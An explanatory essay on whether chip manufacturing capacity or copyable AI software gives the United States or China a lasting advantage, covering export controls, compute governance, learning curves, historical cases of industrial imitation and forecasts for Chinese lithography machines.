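# Hardware Production Capacity and Software Know-How as Lasting Advantages in Technology Competition

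## What counts as production capacity or know-how, and when does an advantage last?

States compete in technology partly with things that must be manufactured, such as computer chips, machine tools, ships and drones, and partly with things that anyone who has them can copy, such as program code, scientific methods and trained artificial intelligence (AI) models. A country can be ahead in one and behind in the other. Policymakers argue most about the United States and China. American companies design the best AI chips and build the strongest models, while China has a much larger manufacturing base and several AI laboratories not far behind the American ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used broad export controls to keep the most advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these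 controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Whether chips are the right thing to guard depends on how long a rival would need to reproduce them compared with everything else it might want.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, so the time needed to copy it depends on the file's size and the speed of the connection. A model with 750 billion parameters, at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up 750 gigabytes, or 6 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is about this size. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* lists 753 billion parameters, and the *GLM-5.2* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers a one-byte-per-parameter version to anyone.

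Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. ASML began its EUV programme in 1997, shipped prototypes in 2006 and shipped a first production system in 2013. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips came out in 2019, according to *Making EUV*, which Hofman (2022) wrote for the company. Getting from the start of the programme to that product took 22 years, more than 100,000 times as long as the file transfer.

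The comparison is not entirely fair, because ASML had to invent the machine and a follower only has to reproduce it, but reproduction is also slow. China has a prototype that generates EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip, according to Reuters reporting relayed by TrendForce (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts a commercial Chinese machine from the late 2030s onward, and the experts in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that a viable one will arrive within a decade.

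### What the two things are made of

Production capacity means the ability to make a physical product in volume, at acceptable quality and cost. It includes tools, materials, suppliers and trained staff as well as the factory. Software know-how means code, algorithms (the procedures a program follows), trained models, and the skill of the people who make them.

Hardware capacity and software know-how each contain a good deal of the other. ASML describes its machines as a hybrid of hardware and software, with millions of lines of control code that its engineers have built up over 30 years, and says that without its software customers could not manufacture at dimensions of 10 nanometres or below. The company employs over 4,000 software engineers, according to ASML's *Byte-sized engineering*. Software also depends on hardware, since training a model takes a long run on thousands of chips. Both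 depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The AI Futures Project reports that people inside China's EUV project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without what former ASML employees knew.

How long a lead lasts therefore depends less on whether the advantage is hardware or software than on whether a copy works as soon as someone has it. A thief could send ASML's control software abroad in an afternoon, but couldn't use it without the machines it controls.

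An AI model requires three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute, the processing power to train and run models. During training, a program processes vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts the model's weights until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A training run needs far more compute than a single answer, but a model in use produces many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of the computing work. It estimates that one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, while a popular service needs thousands. A country that copies a model in 100 minutes therefore still needs the hardware to run it for an army or an economy.

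A developer can either publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, or keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an online interface. Customers who use the interface send questions and receive answers but never get the weights. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities by collecting the answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is usually the stronger one.

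Engineers design an AI chip with electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit. The software also translates the design into instructions for manufacture, as Barath Harithas explains in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print the patterns, using deep ultraviolet light (DUV) on older machines and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) on the newest and finest. Other tools deposit material, etch it away, clean the wafer and measure the result. Manufacturers name each generation of the process, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means denser circuits, though it no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. Testing then shows the yield, which is the share of chips that work.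 Working chips are packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running, and data-centre operators connect the finished products by the thousand.

### How long a lead lasts

Whether an advantage lasts depends on how long a follower needs to copy what the leader has and how quickly the leader moves on. Suppose copying takes 12 months. If the leader brings out a new generation every two years, the follower is level with it for half of each cycle, and the lead is worth rather little. If the leader brings one out every four months, the follower is always three generations behind. A leader can therefore keep its lead with an easily copied product by replacing it often enough, but will eventually lose the lead if it stops, even if the product is hard to copy.

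The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, began 7-nanometre production in 2018, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC achieved it in 2022. Four years understates SMIC's lag, since making some chips at a node is easier than making them in volume at a good yield. TSMC now produces at 2 nanometres, while the AI Futures Project still puts China's most advanced node at 7. On that estimate, China's best process in 2026 is at a node TSMC reached eight years ago, which shows that a follower can fall further behind without losing any capability.

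*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, distinguishes two things people could mean when they say China is some number of months behind in AI. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose both improve at steady rates. If the leader is *D* points ahead on some scale of capability and gains *a* points a year, while the follower gains *b*, the backward-looking lag is *D*/*a* years and the forward-looking lag is *D*/*b* years. For example, if the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 18 a year while the follower gains 12, the backward-looking lag is four months and the forward-looking lag is six months. The two lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

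In July 2026 scaling01 estimated both the backward-looking and the forward-looking gap for Kimi-K3, the open-weight flagship of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on an index that combines many tests into one score. Kimi-K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward-looking measure. On the forward-looking one, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after its release, depending on the trend line. Part of the difference comes from the starting date, since Mythos Preview came out in April and counting from mid-July would give a wait of roughly five to eight months. The scores are also uncertain, because Kimi-K3's was preliminary and Mythos Preview's was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Still, the usual headline figure is the backward-looking gap, which doesn't show whether the follower can keep up.

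A company can also have a copy of a good model without being able to keep making good ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that whether Chinese companies keep making near-frontier models depends on getting chips at a much larger scale than before. Anthropic competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the answer, but the distinction holds regardless. Scaling01 puts the doubling time for the length of software task that AI can complete at about four months. If that trend continues, a model stolen today will, a year from now, manage tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest models can.

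The same applies to machines, but over a longer period. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. They can print chips for as long as someone can service them. Engineers may also learn something from taking them apart, but that still doesn't give China a factory that builds DUV machines.

### Why compute is easier to withhold

The best-known argument for treating chips differently from the other ingredients of AI comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that four properties of compute make it the best candidate for a government to monitor and restrict.

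Compute is detectable because a large AI system needs a highly visible building. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and data centres have since grown towards the gigawatt scale, as Brookings, the Washington think tank, notes. Detection could still fail. CSIS suggests that China might hide a cluster inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use is normal. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and a chip doing one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Only ASML makes the EUV machines, TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90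 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

Data and algorithms have what the paper calls a "copy problem". After somebody has downloaded a research paper, deleting the original doesn't remove their copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

It would be wrong, though, to read the argument as a clean split between controllable hardware and uncontrollable everything else. Sastry and colleagues grade each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

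| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A trained model scores "high" on concentration because few organisations can make a frontier model. It scores "medium" on excludability because a company can keep the weights on its own servers, but others can use them if someone steals them or the company publishes them.

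The argument also concerns what a government can control, which is different from what gives a lasting lead. If one country can withhold a chip, another has a strong reason to learn to make it, and the paper lists that incentive, along with progress in algorithms, among the limits of its approach. A larger stock of chips also does not translate directly into a better model. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but argued that these totals are misleading because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. CSIS expects this to get much harder once a single training run takes millions of chips.

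### Who thinks what

Advocates of export controls want to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking tools. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that this access is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he treated the advantage as lasting until China can make the tools itself.

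Others think efficient software will overcome hardware limits, a strategy CSIS attributes to Chinese planners. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, there is at least an even chance that the chip restrictions encouraged innovation in China instead of holding it back. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei concluded that the controls mattered even more after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost.

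Others expect the most widely used platform to win, and the Trump administration has therefore set out to export the "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models, as Phenomenal World describes it. According to Brussels Report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, argues that China will move on with or without his company's products and that its researchers will turn to Chinese ones.

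Another view is that broad manufacturing capacity wins, because the country that can build the most will get the most out of AI, whoever trains the best model. Chhabra wants to keep the chip controls, but he gave the senators figures that support this view. He told them that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, that its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large, and that China is potentially far better placed to exploit powerful AI.

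## Why is a factory harder to copy than its blueprints?

A large manufacturing base gives a country a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't soon build the same factories. Rivals can often get the designs quickly, by stealing drawings, taking apart a purchased machine, or reading patents, which are free and contain a good deal of detail. But followers have taken from a few years to several decades to make a product as good as the original.

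### What the drawings leave out

Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to tell anyone how he kept his balance.

Factories depend on the same kind of skill. Metal parts in one American nuclear warhead would bond properly only if workers first removed all the oxide from the surface. The manufacturer tried several instruments for checking this, but none did as well as a worker watching for the metal to turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

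In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, a year longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original. This example comes from a 1995 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed American weapons designers and compared the countries that had built a bomb.

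Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all four years. But the design work was slow too. Yuli Khariton, who led it, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. They struggled to cast large blocks of uniform explosive and to set off all the charges at the same instant. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information hadn't substantially reduced the number of experiments they needed.

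Britain started its atomic bomb project in 1947 with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested its first bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union had no such scientists but took a year less, so a few experienced physicists were clearly not enough to build a bomb quickly. Los Alamos had grown to several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated, as Mackenzie and Spinardi explain in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995).

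Some of their evidence fits less well. Every later nuclear country seems to have succeeded with its first test, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. Yet in the United States, the Livermore laboratory's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore wasn't really copying, though, because it had deliberately tried a new design with a different core material. Some of the designers who stressed the importance of judgement in interviews also had a motive for doing so, as MacKenzie concedes, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

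Missing tacit knowledge seems to delay copying more than prevent it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that its absence is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will make the programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

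### What a newcomer pays to learn

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth every time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found similar curves in many industries, and economists call the rule Wright's law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and *b* is about 0.32.

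Suppose the leader has made 64 times as many units as the newcomer. That puts it six doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, of the newcomer's. If a unit costs the newcomer $100 to make, it costs the leader about $26, so the leader can profit at a price that would put the newcomer out of business.

The newcomer can catch up by selling at a loss while it gains production experience. If its first unit costs $100 to make and it sells 64 units at $26 each, the leader's current cost, it spends about $2,400, takes in about $1,700 and loses about $700. By then its own unit cost has fallen to $26. A government or a bank willing to wait for its return can cover such a loss. Private investors may well not want to, since the leader's costs will have fallen further in the meantime.

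Wright's law describes how cost falls with experience, but larger factories, cheaper materials and better machines also lower it, and a newcomer can buy some of these. If new equipment and experienced staff let the newcomer skip four of the six doublings of cumulative production, the leader's cost is 64 percent of the newcomer's instead of 26 percent.

A newcomer also has to produce enough to bring down its cost per unit. The smallest output at which a factory reaches its lowest cost per unit is called the minimum efficient scale. Fixed costs of $1 billion a year add $100 to the cost of each unit if a plant makes 10 million units, and $1,000 if it makes 1 million. Until foreign customers trust its product, the newcomer needs a home market big enough to keep the plant busy. China has a market that big in most industries, but small countries usually don't.

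The same problems come up at every supplier. A country replacing all of ASML's suppliers would have to go down many learning curves at once, and it could not finish a machine until the slowest supplier was ready. A domestic supplier with a single domestic customer might also never reach an efficient scale.

### Have machines become harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become much harder to imitate over the past century because they have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each component can interfere with others.

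A follower whose parts are almost as good as the leader's can end up with a much worse machine, because small failure rates add up across many parts. As a simplified example, suppose a machine works only if all its parts work, and each part is 99.9 percent reliable. With 300 parts the machine works 74 percent of the time, and with 3,000 parts it works 5 percent of the time.

Gilli and Gilli say that an imitator now needs far more "absorptive capacity", meaning laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. During the First World War, carmakers could move into aircraft production using their existing factories, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today even a company that builds military aircraft can't easily switch to warships. The knowledge is also spread over many more people. More than 6,000 engineers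 worked on the American F-35 fighter, so one defector could tell a rival only a small part of how to build it.

The first of two cases that test the argument is *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906 that made every existing one obsolete. The German navy had ignored intelligence about the ship and neglected the turbines that drove it, yet Germany copied it within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets.

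The second case is the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Chinese hackers gained access to some 50 terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China commissioned the J-20 in 2017, after about 20 years of work. The United States had taken about as long to develop the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior to it. The J-20 was somewhat cheaper, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million against $143 million for an F-22.

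I'm not sure these two cases can show that complexity was the cause.

Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, and its Krupp foundries made better armour plate than Britain's suppliers. China in the 1990s was poor, and the only combat aircraft it had experience building were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China therefore had further to go than Germany, regardless of how complex the aircraft were.

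Two of their American examples are more convincing, because the country and its industry stayed much the same. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force found that restarting it would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for all 194 aircraft. The United States also lost the ability to make a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank. Few records of the process survived and most of the experts had left, so recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million.

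In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley agreed with the Gillis about the most advanced weapons but pointed out that many military technologies that spread are much easier to master. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the general rise in complexity matters more than differences between types of innovation. Farley's point still limits what their theory can explain. Their test of whether the copy equals the original is also demanding. By most outside estimates, China has since built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and an air force may prefer a large fleet of good aircraft to a few excellent ones.

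### The advantages of arriving late

Gilli and Gilli wrote partly against the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who thought that latecomers had important advantages. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that a backward country doesn't simply repeat the history of the advanced ones, and that its industry may grow at a different speed once it starts. Such a country can borrow from a large stock of existing inventions, go straight to the latest machines and avoid the leader's mistakes, and it has few owners of old machines who would resist the change. It lacks capital, which in Gerschenkron's account the banks supplied in Germany and the state supplied in Russia. Institutions like these could cover the newcomer's $700 loss in the example above. China-US Focus, an online magazine, has applied Gerschenkron's theory to China's military and doubts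 that the United States can stay ahead through technology in the long run.

Time also helps the latecomer, because manufacturers gradually build tacit knowledge into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains someone to use it. Similarly, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to bring in one of its inventor's students, but companies can now buy accelerators for industrial use.

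Knowing how a product is made only helps a latecomer if someone will sell it the equipment to make it. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but according to Gilli and Gilli, Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the computers to control them, in breach of Western export controls.

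### Five industries that followers copied

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. Britain banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774 and already forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Americans tried to build similar machines from descriptions, and Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned several that didn't work properly. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship with Arkwright's former partner, sailed to America in 1789 without any drawings. With Brown's money and the help of local craftsmen, he was spinning cotton by water power in December 1790, 19 years after Cromford opened but only about a year after he arrived. The machines were simple enough that one man could remember how they worked and local craftsmen could build them.

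Soviet engineers could copy IBM's programs, but they had trouble making chips and disk drives of the same quality. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964 and began deliveries in 1965. The Soviet government decided in the late 1960s to copy the design, largely so that it could use the software already written for it. Compatible machines went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. By then IBM was selling the next family, System/370, which it had announced in 1970. Soviet-bloc copies of that family followed in the late 1970s. Meanwhile, Western governments were restricting sales of computers, components and production equipment through a joint committee, CoCom.

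In the 1980s, China began developing the WS-10, an engine in the class of the one that powers Russia's Su-27 fighter. The Russian engine entered service in about 1985, and the Chinese one was in regular use by about 2010, some 25 years later. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's (Gilli and Gilli). China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and a more advanced engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

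Money didn't help much, because even very rare engine faults matter and they take a long time to find. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Engineers have to run an engine for a long time to find such faults, then change the design and test it again. China partly succeeded. At a 2021 air show it displayed J-20s with Chinese engines, whereas the J-20s at the same show in 2018 had mostly flown with Russian ones.

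China overtook the leading solar panel producers within a decade. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia at one of the world's leading solar laboratories, founded the Chinese company Suntech in 2001. European and American equipment makers sold production machines to Suntech and its competitors, and by about 2008 China made more solar cells than any other country. Germany's Q-Cells, which had been the world's largest producer, filed for insolvency in 2012. The International Energy Agency put China's share at more than 80 percent of every stage of panel manufacturing in 2022. A slightly inferior panel still sells if it is cheap enough, so Chinese companies could earn money while they learned. Once they had made more panels than anyone else, Wright's law gave them a cost advantage.

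High-speed trains have to be much more reliable than solar panels. China's first attempt to build its own, the China Star, reached 321 kilometres an hour in a test in 2002 but never became reliable enough for wide use. In 2004 the government invited foreign manufacturers to bid for contracts on condition that they shared their technology with Chinese partners. Under one contract for 60 trains, Japan's Kawasaki and its partners delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese factory built the other 51. The first of these trains entered service in 2007, 43 years after Japan opened its first high-speed line, though China had not been trying for most of that time. In 2017 China introduced the Fuxing, a train of its own design that runs at 350 kilometres an hour, and by the end of 2024 the country had 48,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world combined. From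 the 2004 tender, China took three years to get trains running and 13 to introduce its own design.

### What separates the long lags from the short ones

The lags below are only roughly comparable because some end with a first working machine and others with market leadership, which is a greater achievement.

| Case | Lag | Could the follower buy production equipment? | Could it learn from the leader's people? | Were imperfect early products usable? |
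|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cotton spinning | 19 years, the last one with Slater | No | Only once Slater arrived | Yes |
| Soviet computers | About 7 years per generation | Very little | Very little | Yes |
| Chinese fighter engines | About 25 years | Some | Some | No |
| Chinese solar panels | About 7 years from Suntech's founding to largest producer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese high-speed rail | 3 years from tender to service, 13 to own design | Yes | Yes | No |

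Being able to sell imperfect products helps a latecomer catch up, but help from the leader matters more. The Soviet Union could use mediocre computers and never caught up, while China learned to build trains that had to be safe from the start. In solar and rail, foreign companies wanted China's business, so they sold it the production equipment or taught Chinese staff to build the product. Gerschenkron's latecomer gets ahead through this kind of help, which depends on the leader's companies being willing to sell.

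When established producers refuse to help a follower, or their governments stop them, the follower has to recreate the tacit knowledge and the suppliers itself, as Gilli and Gilli describe. The lag is longest when the product has many parts and tolerates almost no failure. China's EUV prototype fits this description, even though former ASML employees helped with it. Catching up is harder still when the leader advances quickly, as IBM did while the Soviet Union was copying its computers.

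## How long would China need to build its own advanced chip industry?

China already makes 7-nanometre chips, but it makes them on ASML's machines, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has relied on South Korean memory. China will probably need until the early or mid-2030s to replace the ASML machines for 7-nanometre production, and Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to be in commercial use before the late 2030s. China should be able to make its own high-bandwidth memory sooner, and it is already strong in packaging. An AI chip needs all of these, so output depends on whichever is scarcest, which in 2026 is memory.

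### Lithography machines

The wavelength of light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print:

R = k × λ / NA

Here R is the smallest feature that one exposure can print, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process. An immersion DUV machine uses light of 193 nanometres and holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. With k at 0.3, it prints features of about 43 nanometres. At the same k, an EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, prints features of about 12 nanometres.

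SMIC gets past the DUV limit by multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the circuit from several exposures. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. As a result, the chips cost more, a larger share of them fail, and SMIC needs more machines for the same output.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate estimated when Chinese machines could take over this work. They counted only large-scale commercial use, because a laboratory machine may need many more years before a factory can use it. They measured how long ASML and its customers took to reach that stage and added that time to a Chinese starting point. In some estimates the starting point is when each side began developing the technology, and in others it is China's best current machine and the ASML machine that most resembles it.

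The Chinese DUV dates come from two companies. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has had state support since 2002 and has mostly sold older types of machine. Yuliangsheng, one of a group of companies around Huawei, was founded in about 2022 and has a prototype immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. The KrF machines in the table are an early type of DUV machine that uses a krypton fluoride laser.

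| Milestone | How long it took ASML and its customers | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable one (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
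| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 11 years, from the machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 23 years, from the first industry consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 23 years, as above | Serious commercial effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration tools of 2008 to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
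| EUV for 5 nm | 14 years, from ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The 30 years from 1988 to 2018 probably overstate how long a follower needs. The industry spent most of that time working through the nodes before 7 nanometres, but China can aim at 7 nanometres directly. Matching machine to machine largely avoids this problem and still gives the mid-2030s for DUV, so the date doesn't depend on the weaker method.

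But deciding which ASML machine a Chinese prototype matches takes judgement. The project compared the Shenzhen EUV prototype to ASML's tools of 2006 to 2008. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first working EUV prototype, from 2001, the same calculation gives 2044.

Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction hardly conflicts with the late-2030s estimate, since ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The disagreement over DUV is larger, though a fully domestic DUV machine may not be able to make 7-nanometre chips in volume.

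China could beat ASML's pace for several reasons. It knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before settling on tin, so China can start with tin. The government's main chip fund plans to spend $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography among its targets. Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers wanted only tens. AI systems can already help write the control code, and better simulation might replace some physical experiments. Researchers at Tsinghua University are also in the early stages of work on an EUV light source that uses a particle accelerator.

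Other differences suggest that China would progress more slowly. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and helped it solve its problems, whereas Chinese chipmakers have less experience making the most advanced chips and have avoided domestic machines whenever they could buy ASML's. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, was a world leader before EUV development began, while China's suppliers often started in university laboratories. Chinese companies also have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines need, so a Chinese machine could still depend on Japanese chemicals.

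China began producing immersion DUV machines soon after the forecast came out. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies Shanghai Aishengna as the lead company, while Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, names Yuliangsheng as the maker. The plan is to deliver five machines in 2026 and reach about 20 a year by the end of 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Some key parts still come from Japan, and there are no published figures for the machine's accuracy or speed.

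This is a little earlier than the AI Futures Project had assumed, but it doesn't change the forecast much. The project expected Yuliangsheng's first mass-produced machine in 2027 and thought it would resemble one that ASML began shipping in 2009. If the 2026 machines are that good and later progress matches ASML's pace, the 7-nanometre milestone would come between 2032 and 2035, one year earlier than in the table.

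SMEE's latest machines matter less for AI chips because they are KrF machines and i-line machines, an even older type, according to the Russian-language article *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026). The company says that more than 90 percent of the machines' key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also claims that the machines have processed over 10 million wafers and that Chinese makers of processors and memory use them. If so, it has made some progress, because it stopped selling an earlier KrF machine after finding so few buyers.

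Claims like these need checking. In CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin argue that Chinese companies, universities and local governments exaggerate progress because good news brings them money and recognition from Beijing. Their example is a machine from Hangzhou that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. The machine is very precise, but it works point by point, which is much too slow for mass production. Orders from SMIC would be better evidence of progress than announcements.

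### How lithography knowledge leaks

The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen shows how much a follower can get from the leader's former staff and old equipment. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. The prototype makes EUV light but has not yet produced working chips. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus.

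In ASML's machine, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light, which mirrors then focus. The Chinese team has struggled most with the optics, since Zeiss needs months to make the mirrors and few others could make them. The light source is hard too. A Chinese start-up has demonstrated a 15-watt source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, but ASML's production machines use about 250 watts or more. A weaker source needs longer exposures, so the machine prints fewer wafers an hour.

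The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even if the project succeeds, commercial production could be many years away, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

The project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers and gave some of them identity cards in false names. In its wider search for chip experts abroad, China has offered signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. The team also took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, earning a bonus when they succeed. The project needs the engineers' tacit knowledge as well as the parts, because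 somebody has to know what each part is supposed to do.

ASML, a hardware company, has also had trade secrets stolen, including source code for software that adjusts chip patterns to compensate for optical distortion. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment over the theft against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to work in Beijing with government support.

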